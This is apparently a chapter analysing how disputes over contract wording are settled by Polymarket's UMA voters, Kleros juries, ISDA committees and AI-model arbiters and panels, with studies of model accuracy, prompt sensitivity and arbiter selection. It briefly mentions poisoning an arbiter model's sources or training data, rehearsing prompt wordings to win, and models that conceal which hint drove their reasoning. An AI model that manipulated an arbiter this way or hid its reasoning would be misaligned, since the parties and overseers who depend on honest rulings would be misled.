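In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Under the rules described in Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, "Yes" would win if photographs or video showed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, and the answer would follow a "consensus of credible reporting". Zelenskyy usually wore military-style clothes, but at a NATO summit on 24 June he wore what 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* described as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Several major news outlets called it a suit.

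UMA's voters disagreed with them three times. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, 92.74% of the voting power backed "No Suit Yet" in the dispute that began on 25 June, and 93.76% did in the one that began on 30 June. The summit had already taken place, so that answer could be right only if the outfit was not a suit. In the last dispute, which began on 4 July, 93.25% chose "No Suit", and the market closed as "No" on 8 July.

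Estimates of the trading volume range from $200 million before the final review, in CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market*, to $242 million at the close. Volume counts repeated trades in the same tokens, so the losing side lost less than that. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that more than 57% of the trading came in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then traders were betting on how UMA's voters would classify Zelenskyy's outfit.

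The rules didn't define "suit", and the possible definitions favoured different sides. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition, which favoured "Yes", but that most people would not think of it as a suit, which favoured "No". Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the usual Ukrainian word for a suit can also mean a uniform or a matching outfit, which would also have helped "Yes". The rules did set a standard, the usage of credible reporters, and by that standard the "Yes" side had a strong argument.

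More than nine-tenths of the voting power went the other way. One likely reason is that UMA had settled an earlier market in May, when Zelenskyy wore a similar outfit, by deciding that it was not a suit. Following that ruling was defensible because it treated similar cases alike, but it was also the safest way to predict how others would vote. The vote shares don't distinguish voters who thought the jacket was not a suit from those who expected "No" to win.

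### Whether Strategy sold bitcoin in May

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for buying and holding bitcoin. One of a series of Polymarket markets let traders bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, and disclosed the sale on 1 June in a filing with the US securities regulator.

Under the rule Cross quotes in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, "Yes" would win if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title. The primary sources for the answer were company information and blockchain data, with credible reporting as a secondary source. Within hours of the filing, traders put the chance of "Yes" at 81%. Polymarket then added a note to the rules, dated the same day: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does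 not qualify." The price of "Yes" fell almost to zero.

Challengers disputed two proposals of "No", so the question went to the token holders. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that about 98.6% of the voting power backed "No" on 3 June. That result was final. Cross puts the trading volume at $175.2 million, while The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) puts it at more than $60 million.

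The original rule set no deadline for evidence, and Polymarket kept the market open for trading on 1 June, which made little sense if only information from May could count. A deadline does have some merit, because without one a market might pay out "No" in June before proof of a secret May sale emerges in September. The versions of the market with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December both paid "Yes" without a dispute. Those payouts don't contradict the May ruling, since both the sale and the filing came before the later deadlines, but they do confirm that nobody doubted the sale.

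Polymarket's documentation allows clarifications in unforeseen circumstances and directs voters to consider them, but clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". The dispute was over whether this one did. Galaxy Research, part of a crypto investment firm, argued that the issue was whether the original rule, about an event, or the later note, about its confirmation, should govern. One trader who lost $500,000 said that the note forced voters to ratify "No" even if they found it ridiculous. That is too strong if The Defiant is right that Polymarket could not override the vote, but the note did give voters an obvious answer to coordinate on. A holder who still favoured "Yes" would have had to expect most of the others to reject the platform's instructions.

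Nobody can know how the voters would have voted without the note. The fall in price suggests that traders, at least, thought it settled the matter. In the terms of the clause between A and B, Polymarket supplied the standard of interpretation after the dispute had started. If the company running A and B's escrow could add "break-ins through one password count once" after B had sent the bill, A would win before the arbiter read anything. Their clause should therefore allow only clarifications that both parties have signed.

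### Kleros: small juries that grow on appeal

UMA puts every question to all its voters, while Kleros starts with a few jurors and adds more only if someone pays for an appeal. Clément Lesaege, Federico Ast and William George describe the design in Kleros's white paper. Jurors stake a token called PNK in a court for a particular kind of dispute, such as software work or translation. The program draws jurors at random, weighted by stake, so someone with a large stake can fill more than one seat. Jurors read the agreement, the evidence and the court's written policy, and then vote, usually with a short justification.

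Suppose A and B took the password question to Kleros, and the court drew three jurors. Two vote that there was one incident and one votes that there were three, so A wins the first round, but B can appeal. Each appeal goes to a jury of twice the previous size plus one, so the sizes run 3, 7, 15 and 31. If the jury would grow beyond the court's limit, the case moves to a more general court. In many contracts that use Kleros, both sides have to fund the appeal, outsiders may contribute to either side, and a side that fails to raise its share loses. If the seven jurors vote four to three for B, and fifteen jurors uphold that result after A appeals, B's count of three incidents stands.

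Kleros pays jurors according to the result of the last round. The two jurors who formed the majority at the start lose part of their stake, and the juror they outvoted gets a share of it along with the fees. A juror in the first round therefore has to predict how a larger jury would vote on appeal. This discourages careless votes when an appeal is likely. It also gives Kleros the same weakness as UMA, because jurors earn money by agreeing with later jurors, regardless of what A and B meant when they signed.

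Appeals make rulings more consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of potential jurors read three break-ins as three incidents, and each votes for their own reading. A first-round jury of three would reach that answer about 65% of the time, a jury of seven 71%, a jury of fifteen 79% and a jury of 31 about 87%. More than a third of first-round juries would therefore give the opposite answer, which matters for a seller like B with hundreds of buyers on one template.

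Larger juries cost more, though. If each juror earned $20, the three rounds in the example would cost $500. That is worth paying to settle a $1,400 dispute, but far too much when the two counts of one password differ by only $20. Adding jurors also only makes the verdict more likely to match what most potential jurors think. If 60% of them misunderstand how security firms use "incident", each appeal to a larger jury makes the wrong ruling more likely.

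### The committees that decide what counts as a default

A credit default swap pays its buyer if a borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a failure to pay. Until 2009, the two sides of each swap decided for themselves whether an event had occurred, so two pairs of traders could reach opposite conclusions about the same borrower. The trade association ISDA then changed the standard contract so that a regional Determinations Committee would decide for everyone. The parties agree in advance to accept its rulings, as A and B would, but they share that arbiter with the whole market.

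A full committee has fifteen voting members, ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms. Most questions of substance need 80% agreement, or twelve of the fifteen votes. If fewer agree, the question goes to three outside experts, usually lawyers, who hear arguments for each side. All three experts must agree to overturn the view of the committee's larger side if that side had at least 60% of the votes, but two are enough if it had less. The committee publishes how each member voted, so a bank that adopts an odd reading does so under its own name, unlike an anonymous holder of UMA.

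In 2012 the committee had to decide whether Greece's treatment of its debt counted as a "restructuring". The government was preparing to exchange its bonds for new ones worth far less, and it had already given the European Central Bank separate bonds that would escape the losses. Traders asked whether the central bank's deal had already triggered the swaps, since it left other bondholders worse off. On 1 March the committee unanimously answered no. Greece then used new legal powers to impose the exchange on bondholders who had refused it, and on 9 March the committee unanimously ruled that this did trigger the swaps. An auction later set the value of the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers of protection paid the other 78.5%.

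ISDA's definition of a restructuring requires a change that binds all holders of the debt. The exchange was formally voluntary until Greece used its powers, although many people would have called the whole plan a restructuring from the start. The committee's two answers were consistent because it applied one written test to different facts. Polymarket's voters had no comparable test for "suit". The committee's members also knew the definition well, and because it governed their other trades, they had a reason to care how a ruling would affect the next case.

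The committees commissioned a review from the law firm Linklaters, which reported in 2024. Linklaters raised concerns about shrinking membership, since firms bear the cost and legal risk of taking part, and about the appearance of conflicts of interest, since members may trade the swaps they rule on. It also criticised how little the committees explain their decisions. It recommended, among other things, adding independent members and publishing reasons. From a public vote alone, people can learn that twelve firms agreed but not whether they agreed for the same reason, which may affect the outcome of the next dispute.

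### An ending without a shared meaning

Two arbiters can interpret the same word differently even when they judge the same event. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both had markets on who would "perform". Steptoe reports that Polymarket paid "Yes". It says Kalshi's rules excluded people who danced without singing or playing an instrument, but it wasn't clear whether Cardi B had sung. Kalshi used a clause that gave it discretion and paid both sides at the last traded price, 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 cents for "No". Because of Kalshi's definition, the dispute became about whether she had sung, and Kalshi closed the market without deciding that or whether she had performed.

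These systems are good at ending disputes. DL News reports that UMA has resolved thousands of disputes without incident, and even the suit market closed two weeks after the summit. A quick resolution isn't guaranteed, since OpenZeppelin's July audit found no limit in the new code on how long a question can stay open. But in practice the money is usually paid out within days, which A and B could not expect from a court.

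Disputes over wording still recur. In December 2025, traders disagreed about whether a limited test of Polymarket's US platform made it "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). Six months later, traders disputed the word "permanent" in a market on peace with Iran, as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets by early June 2026, more than in all of 2025, though that total includes simple errors and presumably reflects growth in the number of markets. The procedure was still in use in December, when EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported another market with two challenged proposals.

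A ruling can help with later cases if people can tell what it depended on. After the ruling on Greece, a trader could read ISDA's definition and see that the outcome had depended on compulsion. After the suit vote, a trader knew that one jacket and shirt did not count, but not whether the reason was the cut, the fabric or the missing tie. Similarly, if a panel settled the password question by a vote without reasons, A and B would not know how to count the fraudulent email that fooled ten employees.

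## Language models as arbiters, alone and in panels

A language model can rule on the stolen password within a minute or so, for a few cents. If A and B then don't know how to count the fraudulent email that fooled ten employees, they can ask the model about that too, which they could hardly do with thousands of token holders. But the model's rulings are of little use if they are often wrong, or if A could have obtained the opposite ruling by wording the question differently.

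### Choosing the model before the dispute

In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed an AI arbiter for prediction markets in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto, and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The procedure has three steps:

1. Whoever creates the contract picks an exact model version, writes the prompt and lists the sources that the model may consult. A commitment on the blockchain stops anyone from quietly changing them later.
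2. Traders inspect all of this before they put in money. Those who dislike it don't trade.
3. When the contract ends, the chosen model runs with the chosen prompt and sources, and its answer decides who gets paid.

Hall argues that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." If traders know how a model tends to resolve unclear cases, they can allow for that in the price. A and B could do the same, even if neither believes that the model is right about "distinct". Suppose B runs the proposed arbiter over last year's reports before signing, and the arbiter counts 860 incidents where B counts 1,000. B can ask for about $11.63 per incident instead of $10 and still earn $10,000.

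This only helps with the kinds of cases the parties think to test, though software can easily generate hundreds of test cases. In *Generative Gap Filling*, law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) expect careful parties to try something like this. They suggest a "Choice of Model" clause, which names the model and the procedure for settling what a contract leaves unclear. They also point out that testing makes silence harder to interpret. If B sees that the model counts the password break-ins once and signs without comment, B may have accepted that reading, or may have disliked it and kept quiet to save the sale.

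Hall concedes several limits. A model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply a rule inconsistently. Someone could plant stories in its sources or, with far more effort, bias its training data. If every market uses a different model and prompt, traders will struggle to compare contracts. People will also have to decide which models to trust and what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. The last point weakens the case for predictability, because if people can step in after a bad ruling, traders have to predict what those people will do as well as how the model will rule.

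Locking the model doesn't fix a badly written rule either. Hall opens with the example of a market on Venezuela's presidential election, in which traders exchanged more than $6 million. According to official information, Nicolás Maduro won, while the consensus of credible reporting was that the opposition had won, and traders disagreed about which should count. A locked model would have left that conflict in place, but a trader could have asked it beforehand what would happen if the government and the press named different winners.

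A bigger difficulty in applying the proposal to agents is that someone has to describe the password break-ins after they happen, even though A and B can fix the model and most of the prompt at signing. The creator of a prediction market, by contrast, can write the whole question on the first day.

### What agreement with past outcomes measures

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from prediction markets, because thousands of them have recorded outcomes. Chainlink Labs, which develops a large oracle network, had OpenAI's GPT-4o resolve 1,660 Polymarket markets. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, the model got 89.3% right, compared with 98.2% for the answers that people submit to UMA's oracle. It got 99.7% right on sports, so most of its errors were on less straightforward questions. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. But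 most markets are never disputed, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well a model handles contested wording.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied 259 Polymarket markets, all of which had been challenged and had since reached a final outcome. They gave five models the rules of each market, let them search the web, and asked each model three times. They counted the majority answer as the model's ruling.

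| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The search version of GPT-4o was much steadier than the ordinary version but agreed with UMA less often. A more predictable model can therefore be less accurate, though Hall's argument depends only on predictability.

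A model's agreement with UMA doesn't show that its answer is correct. In the market on Zelenskyy's suit, a model would be scored as right for answering "No", whatever its reason, and as wrong for following the major news outlets and answering "Yes". A high score may mean that a model reads rules well or that it predicts token holders' votes well. A trader might be happy with either, but predicting votes doesn't help A and B find out what they meant by "distinct".

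The models may also have seen some of the answers. Wen and colleagues relied on the prompt alone to limit them to information from before UMA's decision, but a search run months later can easily return an article that reports the result. The paper also doesn't give the score of a fixed guess, such as always answering "No", so it is hard to tell how much skill 89.6% represents.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to a dispute, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model got 57% right, where guessing would get 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events and that unclear wording isn't decisive. They may be right, but the models could also have missed ambiguities that traders later found. Either way, A and B can't rely on a model to predict at signing that "distinct" will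 lead to a dispute.

### Testing models against a clause the parties wrote

Arbel and Hoffman tested contract interpretation using questions with known answers. They took real signed contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes. The researchers could mark the answers because they knew what the parties had written. This design addresses an objection from critics of AI interpretation, who have argued that no experiment can show whether a model reads contracts correctly because nobody has access to the correct reading.

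The main experiment used three contracts. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six leading models, each run 20 times. Random guessing would get 25% right. The public got 55% right, the lawyers 59% and the models 88%.

In one dispute, a rapper fell and had to cancel a concert, but the rapper's talent agency still wanted its commission. The hidden clause in their contract gave the agency the full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Only 32% of the public chose that outcome, while the leading models did so more than 90% of the time. When the researchers gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, so in this case, at least, the models were using the text.

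The models did worst on a contract for the supply of plastic bottles. The buyer told the manufacturer that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, the manufacturer made them, and the buyer then refused to take them. The hidden clause allowed the manufacturer to charge for stock made in response to a forecast. The models did about as well as the public at deciding whether the buyer had to pay, but none of the 84 runs that got this right also got the price right in a follow-up question. The clause let the manufacturer charge either the current price or the cost of materials plus storage, but 81 of the runs chose the price listed at the start of the contract, which was easy to find but unrelated to the clause.

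Much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. Across the three contracts, they still scored 68% without seeing the text. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite side, accuracy dropped to 60%, because the models often stuck to the usual term. A larger test on 119 recent contracts showed the same pattern. The models recovered 87% of the hidden clauses overall, 98% for promissory notes, which follow standard forms, and 61% for indemnification clauses, which parties tend to negotiate. Accuracy was 94% when the clause followed normal practice and 60% when it went against it, according to a model's rough classification of the clauses.

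This affects the incident deal. Suppose that security firms normally count incidents by root cause, but A and B both counted by server when they signed. An AI arbiter asked to apply their meaning at signing will tend to apply the industry's meaning instead. The old invoices and the reference cases are there to correct this, but the arbiter may not follow them, given how poorly the models adjusted to the rewritten contracts. The parties should therefore test whether it does before they sign.

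A missing clause also differs from a disputed word because contracts often refer to their own clauses elsewhere. The rapper's contract, for example, mentioned that a cancellation would not affect the agency's right to commission. There may be no such clue to the meaning of "distinct". But A and B's dispute resembles the experiment in an important way, because they shared an understanding at signing that the arbiter could try to recover. Where the parties never had a shared understanding, there is no correct answer to recover, and the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do.

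### How much the wording of the question matters

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stick to an answer when the question is reworded slightly. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked, in nine different wordings, whether the policy covered the loss. One version asked for "yes or no", another for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was not covered.

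Only 9 of 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings of the question. Some wordings would also confuse people, especially the one that asks whether the reader disagrees that someone is not covered. But when the researchers dropped the four most troublesome wordings, full agreement rose only to 33%. With one version of Meta's Llama, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of verdicts in favour of cover by 46 percentage points.

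The models also matched ordinary readers only moderately. More than 1,300 people had judged the same disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. GPT-4 came closest, but only with the plainest wording, where its answers accounted for 60% of the variation in people's judgments. With the most favourable cutoff, it predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub and the policy covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought the policy applied. If A and B choose the ordinary meaning of a word as their standard, an error like this could decide the case.

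These results are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, and the researchers read each verdict from the first word of the answer, which left no room for reasoning. Newer models appear steadier, though less so on hard questions. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, reworded each of five contested disputes 2,000 times. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from the published figures that GPT-4.1's verdict flipped in at most 3% of rewordings in two of the disputes, in 2–9% in a third, and, depending on the measure, in roughly 30–50% in the other two. Arbiters will often face disputes like those last two, since the parties can usually settle the easy ones themselves.

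In 2026, Arbel and Hoffman also found that models' answers sometimes depended on which party the question named. In a test on 145 contracts, they asked models in separate sessions whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time.

They reply to critics that people are inconsistent too. In Choi's data, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, and GPT-4.1's was about 20 points away. This is a fair comparison of consistency, but the predictability that lets both sides anticipate a pinned model's rulings also lets them rehearse in a way they couldn't with a human arbitrator. Before filing, A can privately try hundreds of descriptions of the break-ins on the same model and submit the one that wins most often. B can do the same with its reply.

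A and B can limit this by agreeing on how the question will be worded when they sign. They could choose ten neutral wordings, half of which mention A's position first, and accept a ruling only if at least nine produce the same answer. With a model, this would cost a few more cents. It would expose rulings that depend on how the question is worded, but it wouldn't remove bias from the statements that the parties write.

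### Why three models are worth less than three judges

If one model is right most of the time, three should be right more often, because two can outvote a mistaken third. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested this on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The panel consisted of DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its tables. For every question, each model received the same web sources, answered yes or no, and stated its confidence.

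Alone, the best model got 82.4% right. If three models were each right with probability p = 0.824 and made their errors independently, the chance of a correct majority would be

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.559 + 0.358 = 0.918

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. A panel should therefore reach about 92%, a gain of more than nine points, but the majority vote reached only 82.9%, a gain of half a point. Giving more weight to confident answers raised it to 83.4%, about 12 more correct answers than the best model gave alone.

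The rest was lost because the models often made errors on the same questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that two models always failed on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time. All three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent.

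Some of the shared errors came from missing sources, but others came from misreading. One question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, and its rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. All three models wrongly answered no. One took "Star" to mean a performer by that name. The other two understood the question but reported that the word wasn't in the sources, although these covered the lyrics at length.

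Arbel and Hoffman found a similar average correlation, 0.54, among their six models. All six failed on the same five contracts, each of which had a hidden clause that reversed a normal legal or commercial term. A and B should worry most about this kind of error. If every major model has learned that incidents with one cause count once, a panel will confidently return that answer, even if A and B had agreed on the opposite. A panel does protect them against a mistake that only one model makes.

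Letting the models discuss the question didn't help. In Kota's second procedure, each model saw the others' answers and reasons and could then change its own answer. Final accuracy was only 76.1%. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Kota attributes the fall of six or seven percentage points to confident models that talked correct ones out of their answers, but a net loss of two correct answers is too small to explain it. The models must already have been averaging about 76% before they read each other's arguments, for reasons that remain unclear.

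The fairer conclusion is that discussion changed few answers and did not improve them overall. Kota cites earlier research in which debate between models raised arithmetic accuracy from about 70% to 95%. In arithmetic, one model can point to the step where another went wrong, but there is no such step to check when two models disagree about whether three break-ins are one incident.

### GenLayer's panels of validators

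GenLayer, whose foundation leads the Internet Court effort, builds the panel into a blockchain. The operators of such a network's computers, called validators, normally confirm transactions by repeating the same calculation and getting the same result. On GenLayer each validator also runs a language model of its own choice, so the results may differ. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes how they reach a decision:

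1. The network picks five validators at random and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader's model answers the question, and the leader shares the result with the others.
3. The other validators put the same question to their own models and compare the results with the leader's.
4. If a majority finds the results equivalent, the leader's answer stands. If not, a new leader tries.
5. For a limited time, anyone can post a bond and appeal. More validators join and vote on whether to overturn the answer. If they do, the panel roughly doubles, a new leader proposes an answer, and everyone votes on it. Further appeals can continue until the whole network takes part.

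The contract's developer writes the test for whether two outputs are equivalent. In GenLayer's example for legal analysis, both must identify the same obligations and risks "with no material differences." That wording could itself be disputed when applied to B's bill, because one validator might count 860 incidents and another 870, and people could disagree about whether a $100 difference is material. A and B would do better to ask for a single word, "one" or "three", and require an exact match. They should also forbid GenLayer's fee-saving option of skipping the comparison and trusting the leader.

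Random selection makes it hard to bribe or target a panel in advance, but it gives up much of what Hall wanted, because B can't test the arbiter before signing if it doesn't know which models will be on the panel. GenLayer argues that a variety of models makes the network harder to deceive, but Kota's results suggest that variety corrects fewer honest errors than one might hope. As with Kleros's larger juries, an appeal can correct the result of an unlucky draw, but not a misreading that nearly all models share.

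According to the company's own comparison, GenLayer decides in under an hour, typically for less than a dollar, while a UMA dispute takes up to 98 hours and costs at least $4,000. These are promotional figures, and the network was still in testing. In early 2026, GenLayer planned to run a test network called Bradbury for experiments with the AI, then a stable one called Clarke, followed by security audits before a public launch. Some projects already used its Studio, a centralised simulation of the network, for real work. In June, Stakely (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, joined a new group of validators meant to help expand and test the network. Public reports since then don't appear to mention a launch of the main network.

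The fees may change before that. A validator could save money by approving the leader's answer without running its own model. If all four other validators did this, a panel of five would rely on a single model. Stakely reported in March that GenLayer was considering paying validators 60 to 100 times the cost of running the model, so that cheating would not be worthwhile. If a query costs one cent to run, each validator would receive between 60 cents and a dollar, and a first panel of five would cost $3 to $5, which is still cheap for a $1,400 dispute.

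### Sending the hard cases to people

Voting added little accuracy in Kota's experiment, but agreement among the models was a good guide to which answers to trust. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they were right 97.9% of the time. This group contained 563 questions, or 47% of the total. When all three agreed with less confidence, accuracy was 75%. When they split two to one, accuracy was 58%, little better than chance, and their stated confidence made almost no difference to it.

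Kota therefore suggests paying out on the confident, unanimous answers and sending the other 53% to people. Assuming people got 95% of those right, the combined system would be right about 96% of the time, compared with 83% for the panel alone. The 97.9% accuracy on confident, unanimous answers may be somewhat too high, since Kota set the confidence cutoff on the same questions used to measure accuracy. Kota also proposes letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient. In the experiment, they had to choose yes or no even when their sources contained only forecasts made before the event.

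This scheme needs two changes for disputes over meaning. A and B would refer more than half of their questions to people, because the easy ones would never become disputes. They also can't treat unanimity as proof that a ruling is correct, since the models agree most readily on conventional readings. Their clause could make a unanimous ruling final unless one side points to a reference case or a paid invoice that contradicts it. If one side does, a person decides. B could then produce the two months of invoices that A paid per server.

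A human decision is also unlikely to be worth its cost in a $20 dispute, unless the answer applies to every report of the same type. A person adds most when they can do something the models can't, such as question the employees who approved the old invoices. A person who sees only the same papers as the models may be no better at judging what "distinct" meant, especially since the lawyers in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment did much worse than the models.

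The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is already available for some documents-only disputes. Software analyses the submissions, then a person issues the award in every case. This format would suit a disagreement between A's and B's principals over how to count incidents in a log, if the association accepts that type of case.

How much a human arbitrator adds depends on how independently they review the software's analysis. Kota cites research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was right. The explanation also may not reveal why the model reached its answer. In an experiment that Arbel and Hoffman cite, reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time in most settings. An arbitrator who checks only whether the reasoning sounds sensible could therefore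 approve a wrong answer.

It is also unclear how much of the work an arbitrator may hand over to software. In 2025 a losing party asked a US court to set aside an award, arguing that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write parts of it. The court dismissed the request in December for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the use of AI. A and B would be safer if both agreed in writing to the use of the software. They could also ask the arbitrator to write down a provisional answer on the password break-ins before opening the software's analysis, and to explain any change of mind in the award.

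## Choosing an arbiter that both sides accept

Even if A and B agree on the question, the record and the standard of interpretation, the choice of model may decide who gets the $1,400. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean (Wolters Kluwer, July 2026), reports a test of how much that choice matters.

### The same 99 disputes under three models

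Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros, whose jurors decide matters such as whether a customer authorised a withdrawal. Researchers gave two models 99 of these disputes, along with the instructions and decision rules that the jurors had used. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results.

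They then ran the same 99 cases through Claude Opus 4.8, which decided 11 of them differently from Opus 4.7. Ten of those changes favored Lemon and one favored the customer, so customers won only five cases and Lemon's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The number of customer wins under Opus 4.8 was closer to ChatGPT's than to Opus 4.7's.

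According to the researchers, Opus 4.8 required more proof from customers than Opus 4.7 did and read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

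Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros also advertises its work for Lemon. The three recommend large panels of models, which suits a company whose business is panels of jurors. The cases all come from one exchange, which may have deserved to win most of them, so they don't establish that any of these models favours companies in general. They do show that competent models can read the same case documents and differ consistently in which side they favour. If B found such a difference in its own trade, it could write the model more favourable to it into its template.

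### Five ways to pick from five candidates

Suppose A and B are considering five models, and each model has counted the incidents in the same sample of 1,000 reports.

| Candidate | Incidents counted | Bill at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 860 | $8,600 |
| Model 2 | 890 | $8,900 |
| Model 3 | 930 | $9,300 |
| Model 4 | 970 | $9,700 |
| Model 5 | 1,000 | $10,000 |

As the buyer, A prefers a low count, and B prefers a high one. They could choose in any of these ways:

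- **Alternate striking:** The parties take turns removing a candidate until one is left. A strikes Model 5, B strikes Model 1, A strikes Model 4 and B strikes Model 2, which leaves Model 3.
- **Veto and rank:** Each side secretly vetoes two candidates and ranks the other three. The survivor with the best combined rank wins. A vetoes Models 4 and 5, B vetoes Models 1 and 2, and only Model 3 survives.
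- **Shortlisting:** One side names three candidates and the other picks one of them. A offers Models 1, 2 and 3, and B picks Model 3. If B makes the list, it offers Models 3, 4 and 5, and A picks Model 3.
- **Appointment:** An institution chooses for them. The American Arbitration Association, for example, supplies its own AI Arbitrator, which became available for construction disputes in November 2025, as Sinclair notes in *AI & Dispute Resolution*.
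- **Random draw:** Each model has a one-in-five chance. The average count is again 930, but the bill could be anywhere from $8,600 to $10,000.

When the two sides want opposite things and both know the candidates, striking, vetoing and shortlisting all lead to the middle model. The results differ when the sides agree about some of the candidates. Suppose Models 3, 4 and 5 turn out to be unreliable, Model 5 most of all. Both sides would now choose Model 1 or Model 2 over the other three, though A still prefers Model 1 and B prefers Model 2.

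If both veto honestly, they remove Models 4 and 5, Models 1 and 2 tie, and a lottery decides. But A can do better by vetoing Model 2 instead of Model 4, because Model 1 then wins outright. B can do the same by vetoing Model 1. If both do this, they eliminate Models 1 and 2 and get Model 3, which both rank below those two.

Shortlisting avoids this outcome. If A makes the list, it offers Models 1, 4 and 5, and B takes Model 1 because it is the only reliable one of the three. If B makes the list, it gets Model 2 in the same way. Making the list is an advantage, so a coin toss can decide who does it. Alternate striking also rewards planning. A can open by removing Model 2, and B then does best to keep Model 1.

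In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) looked for a procedure that always passes two tests: no other candidate would have been better for both sides, and each side gets a candidate at least as good as its middle choice. They proved that no procedure in which both sides choose at the same time can guarantee this when the parties act strategically. Shortlisting can, and it is the only two-step procedure that does so whichever side goes first.

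They also had 158 students play either veto and rank or shortlisting for money, with five options worth between nothing and a dollar. Under veto and rank, at most half the students were honest about their preferences, and in one set of rounds only 26% were. Depending on the preferences, 9% to 27% of outcomes under veto and rank failed at least one of the two tests, compared with 3% to 18% under shortlisting.

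Shortlisting was hardly better in rounds where both players had the same second choice. Some students left that compromise off the list and offered their own favourite alongside two bad options. Their partners sometimes retaliated by picking a bad option, which cost both money. Perhaps expecting this, 42% of the students making the list included the compromise. An AI agent told to maximise its principal's payoff would have no obvious reason to retaliate, but the experiment can't show whether real agents would behave that way.

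### When only one side knows the candidates

The theory assumes that each side knows the other's preferences as well as its own. De Clippel and colleagues had in mind unions and employers, who meet the same arbitrators repeatedly. B might also meet the same arbitrators repeatedly if it sells to hundreds of buyers, while A might be arbitrating for the first time.

Return to the five reliable models and suppose that only B knows how they count. A strikes, ranks and picks at random, while B always acts on its true preference. The average results are:

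| Procedure | Average count | Extra cost to A |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlists, B picks | 984 | $540 |
| Alternate striking, A first | 981 | $510 |
| Veto and rank | 977 | $470 |
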